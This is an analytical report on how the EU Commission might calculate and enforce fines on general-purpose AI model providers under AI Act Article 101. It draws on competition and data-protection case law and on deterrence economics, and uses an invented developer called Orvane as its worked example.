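If the ceiling is based only on the provider's own turnover, a large group could keep it low by placing its models in a subsidiary with little revenue. For example, if Orvane has a turnover of €200 million and belongs to a group with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling is €15 million based on Orvane's turnover and €300 million based on the group's.

EU competition law determines whose turnover counts through the concept of an undertaking, which can cover a whole group of companies. According to the European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021), the limit on a fine can depend on the whole group's turnover if the parent exercised decisive influence over the subsidiary during the infringement. The turnover of an investor without such influence is not counted, so Microsoft's turnover would probably not raise the limit for OpenAI.

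The Court of Justice of the European Union has applied the same concept to data protection fines. Its first major ruling, *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), concerned a German property company that the Berlin data protection authority had fined about €14.4 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. The Court held that the concept of an undertaking does not affect whether an authority can fine a company under the GDPR, but that the authority must use it to calculate the maximum fine.

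The second case concerned the data of 350,000 customers of ILVA, a Danish furniture retailer in the Lars Larsen Group. According to Slaughter and May, the prosecutor asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €200,000) based on the group's turnover, but the lower court imposed 100,000 kroner based on ILVA's turnover alone. On 13 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the group's turnover determines the maximum fine, as Ropes & Gray explain.

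Clifford Chance's *Advocate General's opinion on administrative fines under the GDPR* (2024) highlights that Advocate General Laila Medina, who advised the Court in ILVA, distinguished the maximum fine from the actual fine. The authority uses group turnover to calculate the maximum, then sets the fine according to the circumstances of the case, so a higher maximum does not automatically mean a higher fine. The group's economic strength can still matter when the authority sets the amount, because a fine that would hurt a small retailer may be insignificant to its parent company.

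It is uncertain whether this reasoning applies to Article 101. In Deutsche Wohnen the Court relied partly on recital 150 of the GDPR, which refers expressly to the competition-law concept. The corresponding recital in the AI Act, recital 169, does not mention undertakings, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* shows. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", whereas Article 99 uses "undertaking". The Omnibus added that word to Article 75 in July 2026 but left Article 101 unchanged. A subsidiary could argue that the legislators say so when they mean to include whole groups, and that a penalty needs a clear basis in law.

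The Court's other reason fits the AI Act much better. The Court held that a fine can be effective, proportionate and dissuasive only if it reflects the real economic capacity of the company paying it. Article 101(3) requires fines to meet the same three conditions. If a group could reduce its maximum fine from €300 million to €15 million by moving a model into a subsidiary, the turnover percentage would have little purpose.

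The Commission may also be able to avoid the dispute by treating the parent as the provider. If Orvane's parent commissioned the model and sold it under the group's brand, it would probably be a provider itself, and the Commission could use the parent's turnover directly.

The EU courts will probably accept fines based on group turnover, but the Commission's position is less secure than that of a data protection authority. The question matters far more for a conglomerate with a small AI subsidiary than for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI businesses bring in nearly all their revenue. Christoph's figure for Alphabet assumes that the parent's turnover counts.

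### Intent and negligence

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Article 101 states this condition expressly, whereas the Court had to infer it under the GDPR in Deutsche Wohnen.

The threshold for fault is fairly low. In Deutsche Wohnen the Court held that an authority can fine a company that "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not know it was breaking the law. The authority need not identify the employee responsible or show that management knew. The company is liable for anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf. The Court took much of this from competition cases, so it would probably apply the same standard to model providers. If two engineers at Orvane deleted an alarming test result and the board never heard about it, the Commission could still fine Orvane.

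The condition may be harder to meet where the law is unclear, as in the dispute over whether the Act covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. But legal advice alone might not protect the two companies. In *Schenker*, a 2013 competition case that the Court cited in *Deutsche Wohnen*, a company could not escape a fine by showing that its lawyers had considered its conduct lawful.

A court can annul an entire fine if the authority has not assessed whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled a €746 million data protection fine on Amazon partly for this reason in March 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The court agreed that Amazon had broken the rules but sent the case back to the authority.

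### The factors that set the amount

When the Commission sets the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and take account of proportionality and appropriateness. Leaving a page out of a model's documentation differs in nature from failing to test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks. Gravity would presumably include the harm the infringement caused or could have caused. Orvane's infringement lasted 15 months, which should count for more than a similar failure corrected after two weeks.

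The GDPR has a much longer list of 11 factors, including previous infringements, steps to reduce the damage, cooperation with the authority, financial gain and whether the company reported the infringement itself. The Commission can probably consider most of these under Article 101 as part of gravity or proportionality, but a provider has weaker grounds to object if the Commission ignores one. This could matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which reported their incidents themselves, because an authority would have to consider that under the GDPR.

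The Commission must also take into account commitments a provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice, but Article 101 does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A provider that kept most of its commitments would expect a reduction. If a provider signed the Safety and Security chapter and then skipped the tests it had promised, the commitment could count against it as evidence that it knew what it should have done.

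Article 101 refers to commitments "made" in a code, while the GDPR refers to "adherence" to one, so a signatory could claim some credit just for signing. The Commission would probably give little weight to a promise that the company did not keep. xAI could seek credit for its commitments in a case about safety, but not in a case about copyright, where it has made none under the Code. Meta declined to join the Code and could seek no such credit in either case, although the Commission could hardly increase a fine because a company had stayed out of a voluntary code.

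### From a ceiling to a sum

The Commission does not appear to have published a method for calculating fines on model providers. Its Implementing Regulation covers procedure and time limits but gives no starting amounts or percentages. The Commission has no general duty to publish a method, and it described its guidelines on competition fines as a voluntary step towards transparency. A method for model providers could follow those guidelines or the ones for data protection fines.

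In competition cases, the Commission follows guidelines from 2006. Their calculation has six steps:

1. Take the company's annual sales of the product concerned. WilmerHale (2006) specify that only sales in the relevant part of the European Economic Area count, not worldwide sales.
2. Multiply them by up to 30%, depending on the seriousness of the infringement. For cartels the figure tends to be 15% to 20%.
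3. Multiply the result by the number of years the infringement lasted.
4. In cartel cases, add a single "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of one year's sales, to deter companies from even a short cartel.
5. Increase the sum for circumstances such as repeat offending or obstruction, or reduce it for circumstances such as a limited role.
6. Cut anything above 10% of the company's total turnover.

In exceptional cases, the Commission can reduce the fine further if it would seriously endanger the company's economic viability.

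These guidelines replaced a set from 1998 that used fixed starting amounts, such as up to €20 million for the most serious infringements. According to WilmerHale, critics found those amounts too high for small cases. The Commission came to think the resulting fines were too low for large companies.

The other model for setting fines is the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023). The Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, sets out five steps. The authority identifies the conduct to penalise, chooses a starting amount, adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, checks it against the legal maximum, and assesses whether the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

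According to Freshfields, the starting amount depends on the legal maximum. It is normally up to 10% of the maximum for an infringement of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium and 20% to 100% for high. The authority can then reduce it for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Larger companies need no adjustment because their maximum is a percentage of turnover, which already reflects their size.

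The two methods give similar results for Orvane. In this example, Orvane has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, sales of the model in the European Economic Area of €800 million a year, and a 10% reduction because it repaired the model before the Commission opened proceedings. These figures are invented. The percentages for seriousness are too, but they lie within the ranges in the guidelines.

| Step | Competition method | Data protection method |
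|---|---|---|
| Base | €800 million in annual sales | Legal maximum of €300 million |
| Seriousness | 10%, giving €80 million | 40%, giving €120 million |
| Duration of 15 months | Multiply by 1.25, giving €100 million | Already part of seriousness |
| Reduction of 10% | €90 million | €108 million |
| Check against the AI Act's ceiling | Below €300 million | Below €300 million |

Fines calculated with the competition method would exceed the ceiling more often under the AI Act than they do in competition law. If Orvane's infringement had lasted three years and the Commission had set the seriousness at 20%, the calculation would give €480 million before any reduction. The AI Act would limit the fine to €300 million, while the 10% limit in competition law would allow up to €1 billion.

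A bigger weakness of the competition method is its reliance on sales. Cartels make money by raising prices, so the value of the affected sales is a reasonable guide to the damage. But a model's sales don't indicate how dangerous it is. If a developer gives the model's weights away or has not yet released it, the calculation starts from zero, so an accident with an unreleased model would bring no fine even if the Act covered that model. There are also no obvious sales on which to base a fine for refusing to answer the Commission's questions. The guidelines allow the Commission to depart from them in appropriate cases, but it would have to do so often.

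The data protection method avoids this problem because it starts from the legal maximum. It also allows lower fines for small companies. According to National Law Review, an authority may reduce the starting amount to between 0.2% and 0.4% of its original level for a company with a turnover of up to €2 million. For a developer of that size with an infringement of medium seriousness, a starting amount of 15% of the €15 million ceiling would be €2.25 million, which the adjustment could reduce to between €4,500 and €9,000. For a company with a turnover of €250 million to €500 million, the authority may keep between 40% and 100% of the starting amount.

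The bands would fit Article 101 without much change because, as in the GDPR, the fixed sum and the percentage are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The method's main weakness is the width of its highest range. For a very serious infringement by Orvane, the starting amount could be anything from €60 million to €300 million, so the choice within that range would affect the fine more than the later steps.

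The Board also allows authorities to set predetermined amounts for certain types of infringement. The same approach could suit companies that have not published a training summary, because their cases are similar and easy to prove. The Commission would still have to adjust the amount for company size to avoid repeating the problem that led it to abandon its 1998 guidelines.

Providers are not entitled to a formula that tells them the exact fine in advance. The Board cites settled case law that guidance on fines need not be that precise, and it describes the calculation as "no mere mathematical exercise". But the Commission must give reasons for its decisions, so when it first imposes a fine under Article 101, it will have to explain how it arrived at the amount, whether or not it has published guidelines by then.

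## What deterrence theory says about turnover-based fines and fixed caps

A high ceiling for fines does little to make a provider obey the AI Act if the provider expects never to pay one. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, gave economists the framework they still use for this problem. Governments influence the probability of punishment through their spending on police and courts, and they also choose its size and form. In the simplest version, a company breaks a rule if it gains more than it expects to lose. If b is the gain, p the probability of punishment and F the fine, the fine deters when

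p × F > b

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (first published in 1970), gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which makes an expected punishment of $100. This assumes a risk-neutral offender, who treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 like a certain loss of $100. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, consider this a natural assumption for companies and their managers.

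### The expected fine

Suppose Orvane, the invented developer from earlier sections, has a turnover of €10 billion and a 20% chance of a fine if it skips a safety test. The 3% ceiling is €300 million, so the expected fine is at most €60 million, or 0.6% of turnover. Under a law with a $1 million cap, the expected fine would be at most $0.2 million, or about 0.002% of turnover.

By the same formula, a fine deters if it exceeds b/p. If skipping the test lets Orvane release its model early and earn an extra €100 million, the fine would have to exceed €500 million, which is more than the Act allows for a company of this size. The Commission could still deter Orvane by raising the probability of punishment above one in three. With a $1 million cap, no probability would be high enough, because Orvane would still gain about €99 million even if the fine were certain.

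The 20% is an assumption. Nobody has a good estimate of the real probability, since the Commission has not yet fined a model provider. Deterrence depends on the provider's own estimate of that probability, so the first few cases could change how other companies behave.

Delay makes a fine cheaper. In the invented timeline, the Commission fined Orvane about two years and eight months after the infringement began. If Orvane can earn 10% a year in the meantime, an expected fine of €60 million costs it about €46 million in present value when it decides whether to infringe.

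Fining companies that have complied also weakens deterrence. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law then gives people less protection from punishment. If Orvane had a 5% chance of a €300 million fine even after testing its model properly, skipping the test would add only €45 million to its expected fine. Such mistakes are more likely where duties are vague, as with the Act's requirement for "state-of-the-art" evaluation.

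If a fixed cap applies to each violation or each day, the total fine can be much higher than the cap. The table uses the same 20% probability as before and assumes that the authority proves either everything or nothing.

| Rule | Conduct | Maximum | Expected fine at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million in total | Any | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| $1 million per violation | 50 unreported incidents | $50 million | $10 million |
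| $1 million per day | One year without a required test | $365 million | $73 million |
| 3% of turnover in total | Any | €300 million | €60 million |
| 3% of turnover per infringement | Two infringements | €600 million | €120 million |

If the authority detects each violation separately, the expected total stays the same, but the offender is much more likely to pay something. Stigler gives the probability of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)^n. For ten offences, each with a 20% chance of conviction, the probability is 89%.

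How violations are counted can therefore matter more than whether the cap is a percentage or a fixed sum. The outcome also depends heavily on the courts, because a judge who treats a year without tests as one violation rather than 365 reduces the maximum from $365 million to $1 million.

### The case for turnover

The formula p × F > b does not include the company's size. Losing €1 million matters as much to a risk-neutral company with a turnover of €10 billion as to one with a turnover of €100 million. In *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, Friedman (1981) asks whether the rich should pay higher fines. He notes that economic analysis seems to favour an expected punishment equal to the damage, whoever the offender is, but argues that the right punishment can be higher or lower because changing the level of punishment has costs.

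The economic case for basing fines on turnover therefore depends on whether larger companies gain more or do more harm when they break the rules. They gain more if breaking the rules lets them release a model sooner. Orvane sells about €830 million a month and a company with a turnover of €100 million sells about €8 million, so releasing a model a month early is worth far more to Orvane. But if breaking the rules only saves the salaries of ten testers, both companies gain the same amount. Harm probably grows with size too, since a model with more customers can affect more people, though a small developer's model could help someone carry out a serious attack.

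A turnover-based fine also keeps pace with inflation. At 3% annual inflation, a $1 million cap loses about a quarter of its value in ten years unless the legislature raises it. Fixed sums shrink much faster relative to revenue in the growing AI industry. A $1 million fine would have equalled almost three hours of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and about 11 minutes of it a year later.

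Supporters are also partly right that percentages stop large companies from treating fines as a cost of doing business. Orvane could pay $1 million for every model it releases without noticing, whereas €300 million would make a visible difference to its accounts. But a company can calculate 3% of its turnover in advance as easily as look up a fixed cap, so it can still decide to pay if it expects nothing worse than the fine and the gain is large enough.

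### What turnover measures badly

Bageri and colleagues set out the main economic criticism of turnover-based fines. They studied cartels, whose members usually break the law to raise prices, and argued that fines should be based on the illegal profit or the harm to consumers rather than on turnover, which is only loosely related to either.

One problem is that a company's turnover includes sales unrelated to the infringement. Suppose two developers each sell €2 billion worth of access to similar models, but one also sells €98 billion worth of phones. For the same failure to test a model, the 3% ceiling is €60 million for the specialist and €3 billion for the phone maker. Bageri and colleagues warn that companies could respond by staying out of new markets or splitting up their business, though they doubt this is common. The Commission can reduce the unfairness by fining both developers the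 same amount, if that amount is within the specialist's ceiling.

Companies with low profit margins also bear a heavier burden. Bageri and colleagues compared turnover with profit at companies that the Commission had convicted of taking part in cartels. The last column applies the AI Act's 3% to those companies' ratios.

| Company | Turnover divided by profit | 3% of turnover as a share of profit |
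|---|---|---|
| Nippon Electric Glass | 5.8 | 17% |
| Exxon Mobil | 12 | 36% |
| Unipetrol | 91.7 | 275% |
| Panasonic | 117.4 | 352% |

For the same illegal profit, a revenue-based fine could be 20 times as large for one company as for another. The gap may be just as large between AI companies, for instance if one developer rents all its computing power and another owns its chips.

A fast-growing company's fine ceiling lags behind its size, but this weakens deterrence less than one might expect. If a provider expects to grow tenfold before the Commission can fine it, it should expect the ceiling to rise roughly tenfold too. The lag matters more when a company defies an order today, since the Commission may want to punish the defiance quickly.

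Bageri and colleagues' most surprising result is that a fine on revenue can make a cartel's prices even higher. Suppose a cartel sells Q units at a cost of c each and earns revenue R(Q). With probability β, an authority catches it at the end and takes a fraction φ of the revenue. Its expected profit is then

R(Q) − cQ − βφR(Q) = (1 − βφ)R(Q) − cQ

This is highest when marginal revenue, the extra revenue from selling one more unit, equals c/(1 − βφ). With no fine, or a fine on profit, marginal revenue would equal c. The fine on revenue therefore works like an increase in the cartel's costs, so the cartel sells less at a higher price.

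In one simulation, the price is 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs 30, the authority has a 40% chance of catching the cartel, and the fine is 30% of revenue. The fine leads the cartel to sell about 33 units instead of 35 and charge about 67 instead of 65. Consumer surplus, the value buyers receive beyond what they pay, falls by 11.35%. If the authority stops the cartel 70% of the way through the time it would otherwise have lasted, the loss is 7.78%. Only cartels that the fine fails to deter raise their prices in response to it, so the damage is greatest where enforcement is neither very weak nor very strong.

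This result matters less for the AI Act than the problems with diversified and low-margin companies. Skipping a safety test doesn't involve fixing prices, and a developer is unlikely to turn away customers to lower a maximum fine based on its worldwide sales. It might have a weak incentive to do so if the Commission adopted the method it uses to set competition fines, which starts from sales of the product concerned.

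### Replies to the criticism

Some economists dispute that existing fines deter too little. *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* takes into account that a cartel survives only if its members do not betray one another, which depends partly on the fines they expect. It concludes that most of the Commission's recent cartel fines were high enough to deter. If so, the price distortion affects fewer cartels than Bageri and colleagues assumed, but the unequal burden on different companies remains.

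Katsoulacos continued the work with other colleagues and moved towards a compromise. In *Penalising on the basis of the severity of the offence*, Katsoulacos, Motchenkova and Ulph (2017) compared five bases for cartel fines by how easily an authority can calculate the fine, how well a company can predict it, and how it affects welfare through deterrence and prices. The "overcharge" is the amount by which the cartel raised its price.

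| Basis of the fine | Ease | Certainty | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Low | Low | Strong |
| Illegal gain | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Overcharge | Low | Low | Strong |
| Revenue, at a constant rate | High | High | Poor |
| Revenue, at a rate that rises with the overcharge | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Strong |

Fines set at a constant share of revenue are popular because authorities can look up a company's sales, whereas they have to estimate what it would have sold without the cartel. Katsoulacos and colleagues preferred to keep revenue as the base and raise the rate for more serious offences, much as European data protection authorities already do. The Commission could do the same under the AI Act, but it would have to measure seriousness by something other than the overcharge, perhaps the size of the risk that the provider created.

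Even a better base for fines may not solve every problem. In *Cartel Punishment and the Distortive Effects of Fines*, Dargaud, Mantovani and Reggiani (2016) compared fines based on a cartel's profit with fines based on the damage it causes. They found that the rule that deters more cartels may leave consumers worse off when a cartel forms anyway, particularly where the law caps fines.

### What fixed caps do well

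*Penalizing Cartels* (Katsoulacos, Motchenkova and Ulph, 2014) models companies that repeatedly compete on price and can form a cartel. In the model, a fixed fine has the same effects on prices and deterrence as an equivalent fine on profit, and both do better than a fine on revenue. A cartel can't reduce a fixed fine by selling less, so the fine gives it no reason to raise its price further. This result applies to a fixed fine large enough to deter as many cartels as the alternative, and a $1 million cap would not allow a fine that large for a company of Orvane's size.

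Fixed caps are also simple because nobody has to argue about which year's turnover counts or whether it includes the parent company's sales, questions that Article 101 leaves partly open. Katsoulacos and colleagues note that when an authority has little discretion over the amount of a fine, companies have less to litigate and less reason to allege discrimination. A cap removes only some of that discretion, since the authority still chooses a sum below it.

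A low cap protects small entrants. A $1 million fine would hurt a start-up with a turnover of €5 million, but the company would probably survive it, unlike the AI Act's €15 million. High maximum fines can also discourage useful work where the rules are unclear. Bageri and colleagues cite research by Katsoulacos and Ulph, who find that the best fine is low, or even zero, in certain cases where authorities make mistakes and companies can't tell whether their conduct is harmful. Bageri and colleagues doubt that this applies to cartels, which are almost always harmful. The finding is more relevant to AI safety, where a careful developer may not know whether the Commission will consider its tests adequate.

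Modest fines may be enough to enforce reporting duties. If reporting an incident costs a company $50,000 in staff time, a $1 million fine with a 20% chance of punishment gives an expected fine of $200,000, well above the cost of reporting. But if a developer expects to lose $30 million in contracts once an incident becomes known, the fine would have to exceed $150 million at the same probability. A low cap is therefore least effective for the incidents that regulators most want to hear about.

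### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can deter people less than no fine at all. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four never had one.

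| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Centres with the fine | Centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about taking advantage of a teacher's kindness until the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. Or they may have inferred from the fine that the owner would do nothing worse. Before the fine, a parent who was often late could not rule out that the centre would expel the child, and abolishing the fine did not restore that uncertainty.

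Later research shows that the result depends on the design of the fine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examined the 32 children's centres run by the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which introduced a fine in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents first and explained how lateness affected staff. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the town introduced these measures together, the study can't show how much the link to income contributed.

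In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues presented a version of the Haifa situation to people in online surveys. Participants expected to be late less when there was a fine, and the researchers did not find the predicted change in moral attitudes. These results weaken the original finding but don't disprove it, because people may behave differently at a real day-care centre than they say they would in a survey.

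Unlike a parent running late, a frontier developer may well feel no guilt towards the Commission, so the explanation based on information applies more easily. At present no provider knows how severely the Commission will react to a serious infringement. If its first case ended in only a small fine, other developers could conclude that this was the worst they had to fear, and a higher legal maximum might not change their minds.

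### Marginal deterrence

Punishing every offence severely causes a different problem. Stigler observes that a thief who loses a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Penalties should also deter offenders from committing worse offences, which economists call marginal deterrence, so expected penalties have to rise with the gain from the offence. Part of this rise can come from a higher probability of punishment, since authorities pursue serious offenders more tenaciously.

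A low fixed cap leaves little room for such distinctions. Once Orvane has reached the maximum fine of $1 million, further violations under the same cap add nothing to it. A ceiling of €300 million lets the Commission fine a company €1 million for a late document and €200 million for a dangerous release. But Article 101 applies the same ceiling to all its grounds for a fine, so marginal deterrence depends on how the Commission sets fines below that ceiling.

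This can be hard when a company can lie to investigators. Suppose Orvane has skipped a test and the Commission asks about it. If Orvane answers honestly, it faces a 50% chance of a €100 million fine, or an expected fine of €50 million. If it lies, the chance of discovery falls to 20%. Even if the Commission would double the fine to €200 million for the lie, the expected fine is €40 million, so lying costs Orvane less. The total fine for lying would have to exceed €250 million to make honesty cheaper.

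If skipping the test alone deserved the full €300 million fine, the ceiling would prevent any extra punishment for the lie, unless the ceiling applied separately to each infringement. Even then, a total fine of €600 million would give an expected fine of only €120 million, compared with €150 million for telling the truth. The Commission would have to offer a lower fine for honesty or find ways to catch more lies.

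### Harm that exceeds a company's assets

No fine or damages award can take more than a company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The company may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety.

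In his model, x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and ℓ is the loss the accident would cause. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)ℓ. A risk-neutral company that is liable for every accident but has assets y smaller than ℓ minimises x + p(x)y instead. It therefore spends too little whenever a little more care would have prevented losses that fall on others.

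Shavell finds that this problem is less severe if a company pays only when it was negligent. Suppose an accident would cost €10 billion, a developer has €1 billion, and an €8 million safety measure would cut the annual risk of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. The measure would save society an average of €50 million a year. If the developer is liable for every accident, the measure saves it only 0.5% of €1 billion, or €5 million, so it won't pay for the measure. If taking the measure is enough to show that it wasn't negligent, the developer avoids all liability and saves 1% of €1 billion, or €10 million, which is more than the measure costs.

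Another advantage of fines under the AI Act is that the Commission can punish a missing precaution before an accident happens. If Orvane has a 20% chance of a €300 million fine for omitting the €8 million measure, its expected loss is €60 million. The ceiling becomes a problem when safety costs much more, for instance if Orvane must delay a release and lose €100 million in profit. A rich company then behaves as though it had only €300 million to lose to the Commission.

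For cartels, Bageri and colleagues reject the usual defence of caps, which is that unlimited fines would bankrupt companies and reduce competition. They say that the fear of ruin deters other companies, and that an efficient bankruptcy procedure can pass the business to new owners. Sparing weak companies also rewards those that take on debt to look unable to pay.

Insurance could make more money available to victims, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 loss spends 70% of the premium on losses he would not have had to bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require companies to hold a minimum amount of money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may keep out some companies that ought to be allowed to operate despite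 having few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take, and less careful if insurers can't. It is probably easier for an insurer to check whether a developer encrypts its model weights than whether it has tested for every dangerous capability.

### Other ways to deter

Fines tied to gain or harm would fit Becker's framework best. In US cartel cases, the maximum fine is $100 million, twice the offenders' gain or twice the victims' loss, whichever is greatest. But Katsoulacos and colleagues reported in 2017 that US authorities had used a penalty based on illegal gains only once, which suggests the calculation is hard. It would be harder still for AI safety. If a developer skips a biological-risk test and nothing goes wrong, the harm is zero, although the risk may have been enormous. The developer's gain would be the value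 of an earlier release, which the Commission would have to estimate from the developer's own records.

Daily penalties are better suited to open defiance. Suppose Orvane earns €2 million a day from a model while refusing to let the Commission examine it. A penalty of €2.1 million a day would make each further day of refusal unprofitable. Because the Commission already knows about the refusal, it would not need a much larger penalty to make up for a low chance of detection. But it is doubtful that the Act allows such penalties against model providers.

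Personal liability targets the people who make the decisions. A manager who receives a bonus for an early release may ignore a fine that shareholders will pay years later. US law allows fines on individuals and up to ten years in prison for cartel offences. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, treat the choice between a fine and imprisonment as one of the basic questions of enforcement. Prison is expensive for society, so Bageri and colleagues repeat the standard advice to raise fines as far as possible before using it. Individual blame would be hard to prove because large teams develop frontier models, and the threat of prison might drive cautious people out of the jobs where a developer most needs them.

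Bad publicity can punish a company without any fine. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) describe interviews with executives whose companies had been through public scandals. Few of them had seen their companies suffer widespread financial damage, but they cared deeply about their own reputation and the company's. A published finding that a developer concealed a safety test might therefore hurt the developer more than the accompanying fine, especially if it markets itself as responsible.

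A regulator can also order a company to withdraw its model from the market. Orvane's model brings in €800 million a year in the European Economic Area, so a one-year withdrawal would cost Orvane far more in sales than the maximum fine of €300 million. Unlike a fine, withdrawal can stop the danger, at least for customers in Europe. But it hurts every business that relies on the model, even though those businesses did nothing wrong.

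### Escalating sanctions and the threat of withdrawal

Braithwaite proposes in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators arrange their sanctions as a pyramid. They start with persuasion and escalate only if a company does not cooperate, first to a warning letter, then to a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of its licence and finally loss of the licence. When the company starts to comply, they become lenient again. Most cases should end near the bottom, where enforcement is cheap and does not antagonise people who want to obey the law.

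The approach draws on game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do better if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. He found that regulators often do best with "tit-for-tat", cooperating until a company cheats, then punishing it until it cooperates again. Braithwaite reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that companies care only about money. In his view, most obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and constant punishment would destroy that goodwill.

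The sanctions at the top of the pyramid matter even if the regulator rarely uses them. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, one group had enormous powers but almost never used them. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, which could close a television station by revoking its licence, practised what one lawyer called "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite calls such agencies "benign big guns", though he admits that the data could not show whether they achieved more than other agencies. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* later rejected the idea as a general theory, citing evidence that nonviolent resistance movements succeed twice as often as armed ones. That evidence concerns political violence and has little bearing on revoking a licence.

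A drastic sanction works poorly when it is the only one a regulator has. Braithwaite notes that agencies whose only real power is to revoke a licence often can't use it. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is politically impossible except in extreme cases. Companies know this and ignore the threat. The AI Office is better placed because it can move from dialogue to formal questions, a model evaluation, a fine, and an order to change or withdraw the model. But it probably can't impose daily penalties, which would give it a step between a single fine and a ban.

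Orvane's expected fine is at most €60 million. If losing the European market for a year would cost it €400 million in profit, withdrawal is the stronger threat once Orvane believes the chance that the Commission would carry it out is above about 15%. At 5%, the expected loss from withdrawal is only €20 million, and the fine matters more.

Withdrawal also matters more when the possible harm is far above the cap on fines, or when a developer has raised billions from investors but has little turnover. It matters most when the danger continues, since a fine leaves a dangerous model on the market. For a missing training summary, a ban would be disproportionate, and few developers would believe the threat. A ban would also have little effect on a model whose weights anyone can already download, or on a developer with hardly any European customers.

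Whether a developer believes the Commission would order its model withdrawn depends partly on how easily its customers could switch to another. If hospitals and banks could move to a rival's model within days, a withdrawal would cause them little disruption, and the developer would fear losing their business permanently. The Commission would hesitate if they all depended on one model, and the developer would know that. In that case, a narrower order could be more credible, such as one that blocks the model's most dangerous cyber capabilities in Europe but leaves the rest of the service running.

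## How the two kinds of penalty have worked in practice

By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined any model provider, so evidence about how such penalties work has to come from other laws. Four EU regimes already use turnover-based fines, with maximums of 10% of worldwide turnover under competition law, 4% under the GDPR (or €20 million if that is more), 6% under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and 10% under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). National authorities enforce the GDPR, and the Commission handles all the other cases discussed here.

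Fixed caps are harder to judge because most of the AI laws that use them are too new to have led to a fine. The longest European record of fixed-cap fines is for credit rating agencies, which a central EU supervisor has fined under fixed bands for more than a decade.

### The record of turnover-based fines

| Law and ceiling | Company and year | Fine | Share of turnover | Opening to decision | In court |
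|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law, 10% | Intel, 2009 | €1.06 billion | 4.2% | 22 months | Annulled |
| Competition law, 10% | Google (Shopping), 2017 | €2.42 billion | 3.0% | 79 months | Upheld |
| Competition law, 10% | Google (Android), 2018 | €4.34 billion | 4.4% | 39 months | Cut to €4.125 billion |
| Competition law, 10% | Google (advertising technology), 2025 | €2.95 billion | 0.9% | 50 months | No judgment found |
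| GDPR, 4% | Amazon, 2021 | €746 million | 0.22% | 38 months from complaint | Annulled |
| GDPR, 4% | Meta, 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 33 months | No final judgment found |
| DSA, 6% | X, 2025 | €120 million | Turnover not public | 24 months | Under appeal |
| DSA, 6% | Temu, 2026 | €200 million | 0.40% | 19 months | No judgment found |
| DSA, 6% | AliExpress, 2026 | €550 million | 0.43% | 28 months | No judgment found |
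| DMA, 10% | Apple, 2025 | €500 million | 0.14% | 13 months | No judgment found |
| DMA, 10% | Meta, 2025 | €200 million | 0.13% | 13 months | No judgment found |
| DMA, 10% | Google, 2026 (two decisions) | €890 million | 0.25% | 28 months | No judgment found |

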